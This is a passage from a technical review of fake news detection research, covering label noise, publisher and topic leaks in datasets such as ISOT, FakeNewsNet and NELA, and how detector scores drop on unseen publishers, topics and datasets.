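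Opinion and speculation are the largest omission from fake news datasets. FakeNewsNet excludes articles that nobody can verify, and Park and colleagues dropped 97 of 803 partisan articles (12%) for the same reason. Such writing is common in the news. When Verhoeven and colleagues had a language model rate the subjectivity of NELA articles, it rated about 73% "mixed" or above, and reliable publishers also produced many subjective articles. If a disinformation campaign mostly publishes opinion, or material that few people read, a dataset built from fact-checks will contain little that resembles it.

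A fact-checker can also settle claims that a detector cannot, because the fact-checker knows who said what and when, while the dataset may keep only the words. "The senator said the earth is flat" is impossible to judge without knowing which senator. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) investigated how common this is, as part of the largest audit so far. They collected 75 datasets and examined 36 sets of short claims and 9 sets of longer texts, though not every test suited every dataset.

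Eight experts read 1,230 claims from 29 of the datasets, and each concluded that at least half of the claims were impossible to assess without looking something up. Allowing a web search helped, but 24 of the 29 datasets, including LIAR, still missed the lenient standard of having three quarters of their claims assessable. FEVER passed, partly because its claims are artificial, written by people who altered sentences from Wikipedia. Six of the nine datasets of longer texts, which give more context, passed, including ISOT, but a language model judged these.

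When nobody can assess a claim from its text alone, a text-only detector has to guess, unless the dataset contains other clues to the label.

### Testing datasets with very simple programs

One way to look for such routes is to train a program too crude to judge truth and see how well it does. Zhou and colleagues used a bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. It reached about 78% accuracy on FakeNewsNet using only the articles' titles. The language model BERT reached 81% using both the titles and the full articles.

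The words that counted most towards "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while "season" and "awards" were among those that counted most towards "reliable". The dataset's real articles cover a wide range of subjects, but its fake articles are full of famous names because GossipCop investigated rumours about celebrities. A program that treats any headline about Brad Pitt as suspicious would do fairly well on FakeNewsNet but be useless elsewhere.

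The list of words is better evidence of a shortcut than the small gap between 78% and 81%. About three quarters of the articles in FakeNewsNet are real. If Zhou and colleagues kept those proportions, a program that called every article real would score about 75%, and neither model learned much.

The r/Fakeddit dataset contains about a million posts from the discussion site Reddit, each labeled according to the forum it came from. The bag-of-words model scored 86.91% on it, slightly more than the 86.44% that the BERT-based models had achieved. Its strongest cues included words that identify a post's forum and therefore its label, such as "psbattle", a tag that members of one forum put on photographs they offer for others to edit, and "mrw", short for "my reaction when".

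A simple model's success doesn't prove that a dataset is flawed, because some tasks are easy. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both the gap and the features. A small gap is a warning if the features have no sensible connection to reliability.

Thibault and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale. They gave a classifier only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset and flagged the datasets on which it did suspiciously well. They flagged six of the claim datasets and six of the nine sets of longer texts, including ISOT. In TruthSeeker2023, a set of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician other than Trump is labeled "false".

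They then tried a classifier that saw only the date. ISOT failed this test too. The problem was worst in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two older collections of rumours, where the date alone gave an F1 above 80%. GPT-4, which read the tweets but couldn't search the web, scored 66.5% and 55.8% on the two datasets. This is probably because the builders collected true and false items at different times. A detector trained on these datasets can use any clue to a tweet's date, such as the name of an event in that week's news.

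Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. LIAR passed the word test, but that rules out only shortcuts that depend on its 40 most common words.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Even when detectors are tested against the same noisy labels, the noise can distort comparisons between them, depending on which articles each detector gets wrong.

Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 articles and that 100 of them are mislabelled. One detector judges content and is right about 95% of the articles, and its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. It is right about 855 of the 900 correctly labelled articles, and these are scored as correct. It is also right about 95 of the 100 mislabelled articles, but these are scored as errors. On the other 5, it makes the same mistake as the label, so they are scored as correct. Its score is therefore about 860 out of 1,000, or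 86%. A second detector recognises publishers and repeats their ratings, which are also the labels, so it scores 100%.

| Detector | Right about the article | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Judges content | 95% | 86% |
| Repeats the publisher's rating | 90% | 100% |

The benchmark puts the worse detector first by 14 points.

More generally, let η be the share of wrong labels and *p* the detector's true accuracy. If the detector's errors are independent of the label errors, its expected score is

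$$p(1-\eta) + (1-p)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

When fewer than half of the labels are wrong, measured accuracy rises with true accuracy, *p*. Independent noise therefore shrinks the differences between detectors but doesn't change their order, except by chance. With 10% noise, a true difference of 5 points shows up as 4. Label errors can otherwise reverse the order only if they are related to at least one detector's errors. Publisher-level labels make that likely because their errors follow a rule that a detector can learn. Errors that arise because a search engine occasionally returns the wrong article are harder to predict, so they are less likely to reverse a ranking.

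A detector that scores 99% differs from the labels on 1% of articles, so its true accuracy is within one point of the labels' own accuracy. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the detector classifies 89% to 91% of the articles correctly. On the 662 articles in the table from Park and colleagues, a detector that matched the publisher ratings 99% of the time would classify about half of the articles correctly, and a perfect fact-checker would score 51% against those ratings.

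Park and colleagues also trained a detector on their corrected labels, using hand-designed features such as emotional words and the number of question marks. In an earlier study, the same features and method had scored 87.85% on publisher-level labels, but they scored 74.5% on the article-level labels. Park and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 58.9%, which doesn't match their own counts, since labeling every article true would be right for 516 of the 706, or 73%. Compared with 73%, the detector's score suggests it had learned almost nothing about truth. It was right about 81.5% of left-leaning articles and 65.9% of right-leaning ones, and labeling everything true would have scored 80% and 64%. The drop from 87.85% may partly reflect a smaller training set, as the corrected labels provided fewer than 600 articles for training.

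Noise can also make a detector look worse than it is, as it did for the content-judging detector in the example. Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4 a web search tool and had two experts read its explanations for 100 verdicts that disagreed with the labels in LIAR-New, another set of PolitiFact claims. The experts agreed that 55 of the explanations were valid and 30 were not. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came from a fake video, but the dataset doesn't mention the video, and the statement alone is true. On FEVER, 38 of 100 such explanations were valid. For the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place", GPT-4 objected that Vietnam is not just a place but a country.

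These judgements are uncertain, because the two experts initially agreed on only 60% of the explanations. Still, the detectors compared in published work often differ by only one or two points, and noise on this scale could easily account for that. Thibault and colleagues suggest a low-effort safeguard: reading at least 25 random verdicts that are correct according to the labels and 25 that are wrong. They estimate that this would have revealed the problems with unassessable claims and valid answers in most of the datasets they examined.

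### When publisher labels are good enough

Verhoeven and colleagues know that publisher-level labels are noisy but defend them because fact-checkers can examine only a tiny, unusual selection of articles. After cleaning, the NELA data contain 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers over six years, including the opinion pieces and routine reports that fact-checkers skip. That variety lets researchers test a detector on new topics, periods and publishers.

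The defence of publisher-level labels rests on two assumptions. The first is that articles from reliable publishers are more factual on average, which is much weaker than assuming that every label is right. Park and colleagues' figures support it, but only narrowly. The second is that whatever hurts a detector's performance on publisher-level labels, such as an unfamiliar topic, would also hurt it on article-level labels. This is plausible, but testing it would require a large and varied set of article-level labels, and publisher-level labels are used because no such set is available.

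Combining ratings from several bodies makes an outlet's score less likely to reflect one organisation's quirks. Lin and colleagues combined existing ratings into scores for 11,520 news sites, and Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* pool lists in a similar way. But a combined score still applies to the outlet, not to individual articles. Even if six bodies correctly rate the *Daily Mail* as unreliable, the Roy Moore story could still be true.

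Publisher labels therefore work best for questions about publishers, or about changes over time. Errors that raise or lower the figures similarly in every month have little effect on a trend. The lists used by Bozarth and colleagues gave very different totals, but every combination of them showed the share of fake news rising during the general election campaign. The lists also consistently showed that fake news sites gave more of their coverage to Clinton's emails than traditional outlets did.

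Publisher labels are a poor standard for judging single articles, particularly those from partisan outlets that mix accurate and misleading stories. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, found signs that detectors are biased against credible news sites that are small or lean conservative.

Publisher ratings are also of limited use against organisers who can abandon a website once it has a bad reputation. When Bozarth and colleagues checked PolitiFact's list of fake news sites, 68.9% were no longer active. Some had probably just failed, but anyone who moves to a new address starts without a rating. A fake account that posts its own text also has no publisher to rate.

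## Experiments that close leaks between training and test data

An audit can show that a dataset contains clues to its labels, but not how much a detector's score depends on them. To measure that, researchers remove a clue, or divide the data so that the clue no longer helps, and score the detector again. A clue is a *leak* if it gives away the labels of test items but would not work in real use. Splitting the data at random allows both *source leakage* and *topic leakage*. Source leakage occurs when the same publishers appear in the training and test data, so that a detector can score well by recognising the publisher. Topic leakage occurs when an article's subject reveals its label, or when the training and test data share subjects, so that a detector can score well by recognising the subject.

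### Removing three leaks from ISOT

Verma found three leaks in ISOT, the dataset whose real articles all come from Reuters. The first is the subject heading. Real articles are labeled "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while fake ones have one of six other headings, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east". A classifier given only the heading reached an F1 of 1.000. This explains how Shehu and colleagues' method could separate the two classes with about two features, one of which was often the heading.

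The second leak is the agency's name. Reuters reports typically open with a city and the tag "(Reuters)", which appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The third is duplication. ISOT contains 6,251 duplicate texts, nearly all of them fake, and a random split puts copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. In Verma's split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also occurred word for word in the training set. The true overlap is probably higher, because the check missed lightly edited copies.

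Verma then closed the leaks one at a time, using logistic regression throughout:

| What the classifier saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject heading only | 1.000 |
| Title and text, unaltered | 0.9935 |
| Title and text, without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Title and text, without either | 0.9814 |

Closing all three leaks lowers F1 by only 1.2 points compared with the unaltered text. The duplicates inflate the score less than their number suggests because a copied article raises it only if the detector would otherwise have misclassified that article, and detectors make very few errors on ISOT. On a harder dataset, the same share of copies could inflate the score much more.

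An F1 of 0.98 is still far too high for a program that cannot look anything up, so some other clue must remain. Verma tried to find it by deleting the words that carried the most weight, along with every word pair that contained them. F1 was 0.960 without the top 100 words and still 0.926 without the top 1,000. The clue was also easy to learn, since training on only 543 articles, 2% of the usual number, gave an F1 of 0.933.

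These two results show that the remaining signal is spread across a great many words. The words that pointed most strongly to "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of news agency reports that attribute each statement and date each event. The words that pointed to "fake" included "video", "watch", "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from embedded clips and photo credits on websites. These words reflect editing and page layout, and a site could keep all of them while publishing only true stories. Verma concludes that the detector recognises house style, and that filtering out words can't remove it.

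House style is probably only part of the explanation. The 20 most heavily weighted words also include "obama", "hillary" and "gop", which suggests that the fake and real articles differ in subject.

### Testing ISOT detectors on new topics

Verma divided ISOT by heading instead of at random to see how far the detectors depended on familiar subjects. The training data combined Reuters' political coverage with the fake articles headed "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test data combined Reuters' world news with the three remaining fake headings. The topics therefore differ between the two sets, but every real article in both comes from Reuters. The fake articles in the two sets may also share publishers, which can't be ruled out because the dataset doesn't record which site each one came from.

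The two detectors tested were the linear classifier that had 99.1% accuracy on the random split and DistilBERT, a version of the language model BERT reduced to about 66 million parameters. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and prevalence.

| | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
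| F1 on validation data | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 |
| F1 on test data | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1 at equal prevalence | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| False-positive rate | 0.57% | 5.5% | 0.03% | 77% |

The linear detector's F1 fell by 18.4 points, mostly because fake articles make up only 11.9% of the new test set, compared with 46.1% of the random one. When Verma randomly dropped real articles from the new set until the fake share was again 46.1%, F1 recovered to 0.9427. About 14 of the 18 points were therefore due to the change in prevalence, and about 5 to the detector doing worse on unfamiliar topics.

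Average precision also fell by 5.2 points. This measure depends somewhat on prevalence, because adding real articles to a ranking lowers the share of fakes at each step, but Verma treats it as immune and presents the drop as the real loss in the ability to rank articles. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, and it fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. The chance of a random fake article ranking below a random real one therefore rose from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 78.

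For anyone who has to act on the verdicts, the false-positive rate matters more. It can be found by rearranging the formula for precision. With precision *P* = 0.7011, recall *r* = 0.9498 and prevalence π = 0.119,

$$\varphi = \frac{r\,\pi\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9498 \times 0.119 \times 0.2989}{0.7011 \times 0.881} \approx 0.055$$

So the detector called about 5.5% of Reuters' world news fake, almost ten times its error rate on the random split. At a prevalence of 1%, its precision would be

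$$\frac{0.9498 \times 0.01}{0.9498 \times 0.01 + 0.055 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

The same calculation gave 63.5% on familiar topics. Changing the topic while keeping the same reliable publisher is therefore enough to take a detector from mostly correct flags to mostly wrong ones.

DistilBERT did much worse. It caught nearly every fake article, but it also labeled about 77% of the genuine Reuters reports as fake. It may have learned to accept as genuine only articles that resembled Reuters' coverage of American politics. Part of the problem was a badly placed threshold, since the best possible one would have raised its F1 to 0.80. But its average precision also fell by 12.9 points, more than twice the linear detector's loss. When Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, DistilBERT's average precision on new topics was below the linear detector's every time.

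Nothing during development would have revealed this. DistilBERT's F1 on the validation data was 0.9995, because those articles came from the same headings as the training data. A developer choosing between the two detectors by validation score would have picked DistilBERT.

Verma infers that a more powerful model exploits the shortcut more efficiently instead of avoiding it. The results fit this inference, but they come from one small model trained with a standard recipe and no tuning. Experiments on other data do not show larger models doing worse than simple ones.

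### Testing on unseen publishers

A *source-disjoint split* assigns each publisher entirely to either the training data or the test data. This matches a platform's needs more closely than a random split does. A platform can block sites it already knows are unreliable with a list, so it needs a detector only for sites that nobody has rated, such as those a campaign has just opened.

Zhou and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on the 2018 edition of NELA, using publisher-level labels. They tested logistic regression and RoBERTa on equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, so guessing would be right half the time. The figures for unseen publishers are averages over five splits.

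| Detector | Random split | Unseen publishers | Random split, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles only | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, titles only | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

For the last column, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the ratings among the publishers, so outlets were labelled "reliable" at random. All the articles from one outlet still shared a label, so a detector could beat 50% only by recognising outlets. RoBERTa scored 95.0%, which shows that it can come within two points of its score on the true labels without any information about reliability.

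That result shows that RoBERTa can score well by recognising publishers, but not that it does so when the ratings are real. The test on unseen publishers is better evidence that it does, because RoBERTa's accuracy fell by more than 16 points when recognition couldn't help. Its accuracy was still about 30 points better than guessing, so it had also learned something that carries over from one outlet to another. RoBERTa also stayed ahead of logistic regression on unseen publishers, even when both read only titles, so its extra power didn't hurt it the way DistilBERT's did on ISOT.

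Accuracy averaged 80.4% but varied widely between splits. The standard deviation was 11.9 points, with accuracy above 90% on the best split and below 60% on the worst. With only five splits, a rough 95% interval for the average runs from about 66% to 95%. Someone who ran the experiment once could have concluded that the detector worked nearly as well as ever or barely worked, depending on the split.

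Zhou and colleagues suspected that the results depended on how closely the test sites resembled training sites with the same rating. On all four measures of distance they tried, the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best were closer to training sites with the same rating than the ten it classified worst. But the team measured those distances in RoBERTa's internal representation of the articles, where a correctly classified article is probably already near others with the same label, so the finding is partly circular. The suspicion is still reasonable, and if it is correct, new kinds of site will be harder to detect.

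The errors also varied by subject. Sports words were typical of the titles RoBERTa got right, and political words of those it got wrong. An average over all subjects may therefore overstate how well the detector handles the articles a political campaign would publish.

Taking the majority prediction across each outlet's articles helped somewhat. RoBERTa then classified 85.1% of unseen outlets correctly, compared with 69.3% for always guessing the more common rating. It did worse on outlets with fewer than 100 articles, and a newly created site starts with very few.

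Bozarth and Budak had found much the same thing with detectors that other teams had built. They reviewed 23 detectors and obtained usable code for five. They tested each of the five on a conventional random split, on articles published after the training period, and on sites absent from the training data. One detector, which counted common words and word pairs, had an AUC of 0.97 on a random split of NELA and 0.72 on unseen sites. Bozarth and Budak had already deleted about 4,100 names of news sites from the texts, but they suggest that the texts still contained smaller habits of each outlet, such as the *New York Times*'s custom of calling the president "Mr."

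Performance fell less for detectors that relied less on particular words. On a second dataset, of articles that Twitter users shared during the 2016 election campaign, the AUC of a detector based on measures of style and emotional tone fell from 0.80 to 0.73. Two detectors that used information about who had shared an article also had fairly similar AUCs in all three tests. But all five detectors performed poorly on unseen sites in the election data, where the best F1 was 0.42. The detector with that score used only sharing information, and its false-positive rate was 40 points higher for conservative mainstream sites than for liberal ones.

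### Six kinds of shift in one dataset

These experiments used different data and detectors, so it is hard to tell whether a new topic lowers accuracy more than a new publisher does. Verhoeven and colleagues built misinfo-general, their cleaned version of NELA, to allow such comparisons. They trained the same detector repeatedly, each time leaving a different kind of article out of the training data.

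The six kinds of shift were time, event, topic, publisher, political leaning and type of misinformation. For the test on an event, the team held back every article that mentioned COVID-19 or a related term. For topics, it used software to group the articles into ten broad subjects and held back the smallest. For publishers, it held back the outlets with the fewest articles. The other tests removed whole political or editorial categories. This table gives the detector's MCC, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts:

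| Kept out of the training data | MCC on familiar kinds of article | MCC on the articles kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 stories | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Some topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Some publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
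| "Questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The first row may be the most surprising, because even on a random split the detector scored far below the near-perfect results that similar models achieve elsewhere. One likely reason is that Verhoeven and colleagues cleaned the data. They masked web addresses, Twitter handles and outlets' references to themselves, and removed any article in which more than 5% of the sentences also appeared in other articles from the same publisher. Another likely reason is that they left most of the internal weights fixed in their detector, the pretrained language model DeBERTa-v3, which limits how much it can memorise. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

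Publishers seem to have been harder to recognise in Verhoeven and colleagues' data than in Zhou and colleagues'. When Verhoeven and colleagues used the same kind of model to identify an article's publisher, it reached an MCC of only 0.18 and succeeded mainly with the most prolific outlets. They conclude that recognising publishers can't entirely explain the detector's performance. This result isn't exactly comparable with the one from the shuffled ratings, because picking one publisher out of dozens or hundreds is much harder than deciding which of two groups it belongs to.

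Testing on unseen publishers lowered MCC by about 0.1, less than the team expected. One reason is that a few prolific outlets write most of the articles, so an average over articles barely reflects performance on small sites. The odds of a correct verdict on an outlet's articles nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in the number of its other articles in the training data. Another reason is the variety of the training data. When the team kept only the most prolific publisher in each category, the gap between familiar and unseen publishers grew from 0.1 to about 0.5, although the detector still trained on hundreds of thousands of articles. ISOT, which has one reliable publisher, is much more like that narrow version than the full one.

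The detector performed no worse on COVID-19 stories, even though the pandemic brought new vocabulary and a great deal of new misinformation. Established outlets seem to have written about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else. But the test was fairly easy because the publishers were already familiar, and search terms such as "mask" and "lockdown" also brought in stories that only touch on the pandemic. The result shows that a new event need not hurt a detector's performance when the sources are familiar, but a new campaign reacting to a crisis would involve unfamiliar sources.

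Leaving out right-leaning publishers caused the largest loss, lowering MCC from 0.56 to 0.19. Results worsened for both reliable and unreliable articles, so the detector wasn't simply missing more misinformation. Unreliable publishers in this dataset lean right much more often than left, so this split also removed many of the detector's examples of unreliable news. The unfamiliar political outlook may therefore account for only part of the drop.

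The result for "questionable" sources, Media Bias/Fact Check's category for outlets with extreme bias or propaganda, is more relevant to disinformation campaigns. Leaving these outlets out of the training data lowered MCC from 0.43 to 0.23, while leaving out conspiracy and pseudoscience sites made almost no difference. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that questionable sources try to imitate reliable news, while conspiracy sites are easier to detect because they write about distinctive subjects. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the theory that a detector relying on style will miss sources that copy the style of reliable news.

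Prompted language models can also introduce source leakage, because their training data may contain information about the publishers. On a sample of 28,000 articles, two reasoning models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek's reasoner, reached MCCs of 0.46 and 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the trained detector. The reasoning models' written explanations often drew on prior information about the reliability of publishers and people quoted in the article. A human moderator would use such information too, but a source-disjoint test set could not include those publishers, because they appeared in the models' training data. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore expect the scores to overestimate how well such models would do on unfamiliar sources.

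### Whether detectors go out of date

News changes constantly, so it seems obvious that a detector should get worse with age. The evidence on how fast this happens is contradictory.

Some studies found that accuracy fell steeply when detectors were trained on posts from one period and tested on posts from another. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, compared such splits with random ones on four datasets of social media rumours and found that random splits overestimated performance on all four. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) reports that the best detector on Twitter15 lost at least 39.4% of its accuracy when the split was chronological, and did worse than random guessing on some measures. In *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal* (2022), detectors trained on the first three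 months of a COVID-19 misinformation dataset also drifted towards the accuracy of random guessing.

Other studies found little decline. In *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019) tested detectors based on features such as writing style and reported that they deteriorated more slowly than expected. Verhoeven and colleagues cite that study as evidence of a quick decline, nearly the opposite of its conclusion. Zhou and colleagues trained on NELA articles from 2018, tested on each month of 2019, and saw no clear trend. On ISOT, once Verma had matched the prevalence, the linear detector's F1 was 0.991 on both the chronological and random splits, and DistilBERT did almost as well on the chronological split as on the random one.

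These findings are easier to reconcile if time itself does little harm and accuracy falls because of other things that change with it. In the rumour studies, for example, performance on Twitter15 fell whether the detectors were trained on earlier posts and tested on later ones or the other way round. A detector trained on later posts can't be out of date when tested on earlier ones, so the likely cause is unfamiliar events. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* concludes that the detectors were accurate only on posts very similar to ones in the training data, and a random split puts many such posts in the test set. The audits also showed that the date of a Twitter15 post is a strong clue to its label, and a chronological split makes that clue useless.

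Publishers' habits change much more slowly than events. If the labels come from publishers and the same publishers appear before and after the cut-off date, a detector that recognises their style will keep scoring well. In that case, a slow decline in accuracy is a sign that this shortcut still works. Verma therefore warns that a chronological split, which researchers often recommend as a more realistic test, would not have exposed the problem with ISOT.

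The results from misinfo-general fit this account, with a qualification. A detector trained on articles from 2020 had an MCC of 0.47 on that year, 0.47 on 2021 and 0.45 on 2022, and those three editions share most of their publishers. The 2017 edition shares few publishers with the later ones, and detectors trained on any other year scored much lower on it, between 0.26 and 0.34. But even on publishers seen in training, the average score across years fell from 0.46 to 0.33, a drop at least as large as the loss on unseen publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues describe the variation over time as smaller than they expected, which is fair for neighbouring years but not for distant ones. The mix of reliable and unreliable articles also differed a lot from year to year.

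A change of publishers can be mistaken for the effect of time in other studies too. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT on NELA articles from 2019. Its F1 was 0.787 on the 2019 edition but 0.613 on the 2020 edition, which uses the same labelling rules. Between the two editions, the full collection grew from 261 sources to 519, and the share of fake articles in the data the team used rose from 22% to 52%. The 17-point drop combines the effects of new events, new outlets and a different proportion of fake articles, and the experiment can't separate them.

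The features a detector uses also affect how quickly it loses accuracy. *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (2019) divided political news by year from 2013 to 2018, trained detectors on one year at a time and tested them on the others. A detector that avoided topical clues beat one based on content in every comparison. Topics changed a great deal over those years. Donald Trump hardly featured in the early political coverage, and by 2017 "Clinton" was being replaced by "Russia" and "FBI". *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (2019) tested a detector based on how stories spread through a social network and found that it got slightly worse only after 180 days.

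A detector's accuracy may also fall only slightly because it was low to begin with. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) trained a text-based detector on one month of news and tested it on later articles from sources it had never seen. Over ten months, its accuracy fell by at most 11 points, from 0.61 to 0.50. If the test classes were balanced, as the sampling suggests, accuracy started not far above chance and fell to chance.

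### Topic, source and date change together

None of these experiments fully isolates a single cause. The headings Verma used to divide ISOT differ in topic, but also in collection date and in the part of a publisher's output they cover. Publishers specialise, so holding back a publisher also removes some topics, and holding back a topic removes much of what certain publishers write. Verhoeven and colleagues checked for this and found that their publisher and topic test sets overlapped by 6% to 33% more than expected by chance, depending on the year. They consider that small enough to treat the two as separate tests. But because they held back the publishers with the fewest articles, the publisher test also measures how well the detector works on small outlets.

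Zhou and colleagues recommend splitting by both source and date, even though date made little difference in their own results. More than 60 of the outlets in their data covered the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico within two days in October 2018. A more powerful model might learn the label of such a story from one outlet and apply it to another outlet's coverage. A combined split guards against this, but if the score falls, researchers can't tell which leak was responsible.

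The labels are a harder problem, because a better split doesn't change them. In NELA and misinfo-general, the correct answer for an article from an unseen publisher is still that publisher's rating. RoBERTa's 80.4% therefore measures how well it predicts the ratings of unfamiliar outlets. In Park and colleagues' sample of partisan articles, such ratings agreed with a check of the article itself only about half the time. Closing the leaks stops a detector from using memorized publisher ratings, but it can still score well by inferring what kind of publisher an article comes from. Preventing that requires true and false articles from the same outlet. Verma suggests finding them by using stories that an outlet later retracted or corrected, and by matching articles by outlet and subject.

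## Experiments that train on one dataset and test on another

However strictly researchers split a single dataset, the same team collected all the articles and the same rule produced all the labels. To change both, researchers can train a detector on one dataset and run it, without any adjustment, on a second dataset that somebody else built. They then compare the result with the detector's score on held-back items from the first dataset.

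The training and test datasets can differ in their publishers, subjects, dates, text lengths, share of fakes and definition of "fake". A drop in a detector's score therefore measures the combined effect of these differences and cannot be attributed to any one of them.

### Early results

In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection* (2019), Janicka, Pszona and Wawer trained detectors on four English collections and found that performance fell by 20% on collections the detectors hadn't trained on. The most useful features also differed from one collection to the next.

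A detector's accuracy could drop on a new dataset partly because the subject has changed. Hoy and Koulouri, in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (2022), therefore chose four datasets of political news from around the 2016 American election. Detectors trained on one of these, ISOT, averaged 95% accuracy on ISOT and 52% on the other three. Those trained on another, called "Fake or Real", averaged 86% on that dataset and 52% on the others.

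Detectors trained on another dataset, from a competition on the website Kaggle, averaged 90% accuracy on that dataset but only 36% on others. A coin toss would get 50%, so these detectors had learned patterns that tended to give the wrong answer on other datasets. The labels may have been reversed. The words that counted towards "fake" in the competition dataset included "Mr", "Ms" and "York", which seem more typical of the *New York Times* than of a fake news site. If the labels were reversed, the two averages of 52% are probably too low as well, because the competition dataset was one of the test sets.

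Suprem and Pu (2022), in *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, used nine datasets from the COVID-19 pandemic. Six of the nine detectors had an F1 of at least 0.95 on their own dataset, but about three quarters of the scores on other datasets were between 0.4 and 0.6. Detectors did better when new texts resembled their training texts.

*How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (Iceland, 2023) compared pretrained language models with older methods on titles and short statements. The language models did better when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but on other datasets they mostly did no better than guessing. The performance of boosted decision trees dropped less. Some of that advantage may be illusory, because the trees did especially well on two datasets in which most items were true, and Iceland infers that they labeled many items true.

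### Ten datasets and four protocols

Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, with 12 methods and ten public English datasets. The methods ranged from logistic regression to prompted language models and included BERT and DeBERTa, which the team fine-tuned by adjusting their internal weights using labelled news. The datasets ranged in size from 326 items to 44,271 (ISOT).

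The team used four protocols. DeBERTa was the best method on familiar datasets, and its median F1 shows how much the protocol matters:

| Training data | Test data | DeBERTa's median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | Held-back items from the same dataset | 0.865 |
| One dataset | Each of the nine other datasets | 0.535 |
| 100 fake and 100 real items from each of the ten | The remaining items in each dataset | 0.85 |
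| Nine datasets in full | The tenth dataset | 0.60 |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare, because DeBERTa trained on a variety of datasets in both, and the difference is whether those included the test dataset. The next table gives F1 on each dataset for DeBERTa and for Qwen3-32B, a language model that received instructions but no training on the task.

| Dataset and subject | DeBERTa, dataset in the mix | DeBERTa, dataset held out | Qwen3-32B, no training |
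|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity (gossip) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Cidii (Islamic issues) | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| FakeVsSatire (politics) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Fakes (war in Syria) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Horne (politics) | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Infodemic (COVID-19) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| ISOT (mostly politics) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| LIAR-PLUS (political claims) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
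| Politifact (politics) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Cidii is the extreme case. DeBERTa scored 0.94 when it trained on 200 items from Cidii and 1,800 from elsewhere. When it trained on about 70,000 items from the nine other datasets and none from Cidii, it scored 0.44, no better than guessing. Someone facing a new campaign would likewise have plenty of old examples but few or none from the new campaign.

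DeBERTa did much better on ISOT, scoring 0.83 without having been trained on it. Several of the other datasets also contain articles about American politics from the same years, which may have helped. But when DeBERTa was trained only on ISOT, it did poorly elsewhere, averaging an F1 of 0.47 on the other general datasets and 0.46 on those about a single subject.

DeBERTa did no worse on the Fakes dataset when that dataset was left out of training, because its predictions were no better than chance even when the dataset was included. Every method did poorly on the dataset's articles about the war in Syria, even when trained on the same dataset.

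In the study's protocol that holds out a dataset, the published scores for logistic regression and BERT are identical on all ten datasets, as are those for two other methods. This is very unlikely by chance, so these rows may contain a copying error.

### Genre and subject

Dell'Oglio and colleagues also examined which differences between training and test data reduce accuracy most. They grouped datasets by genre, separating news articles from social media posts or short claims, and by scope, separating general datasets from those about a single event or issue. They conclude that detectors transfer best within the same genre and that a change of genre is itself a substantial cause of failure.

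Their figures support this only weakly. Averaging DeBERTa's scores on unfamiliar datasets gives:

| DeBERTa trained on | Tested on articles | Tested on posts, claims or mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset of articles | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| A dataset of posts, claims or mixtures | 0.55 | 0.52 |

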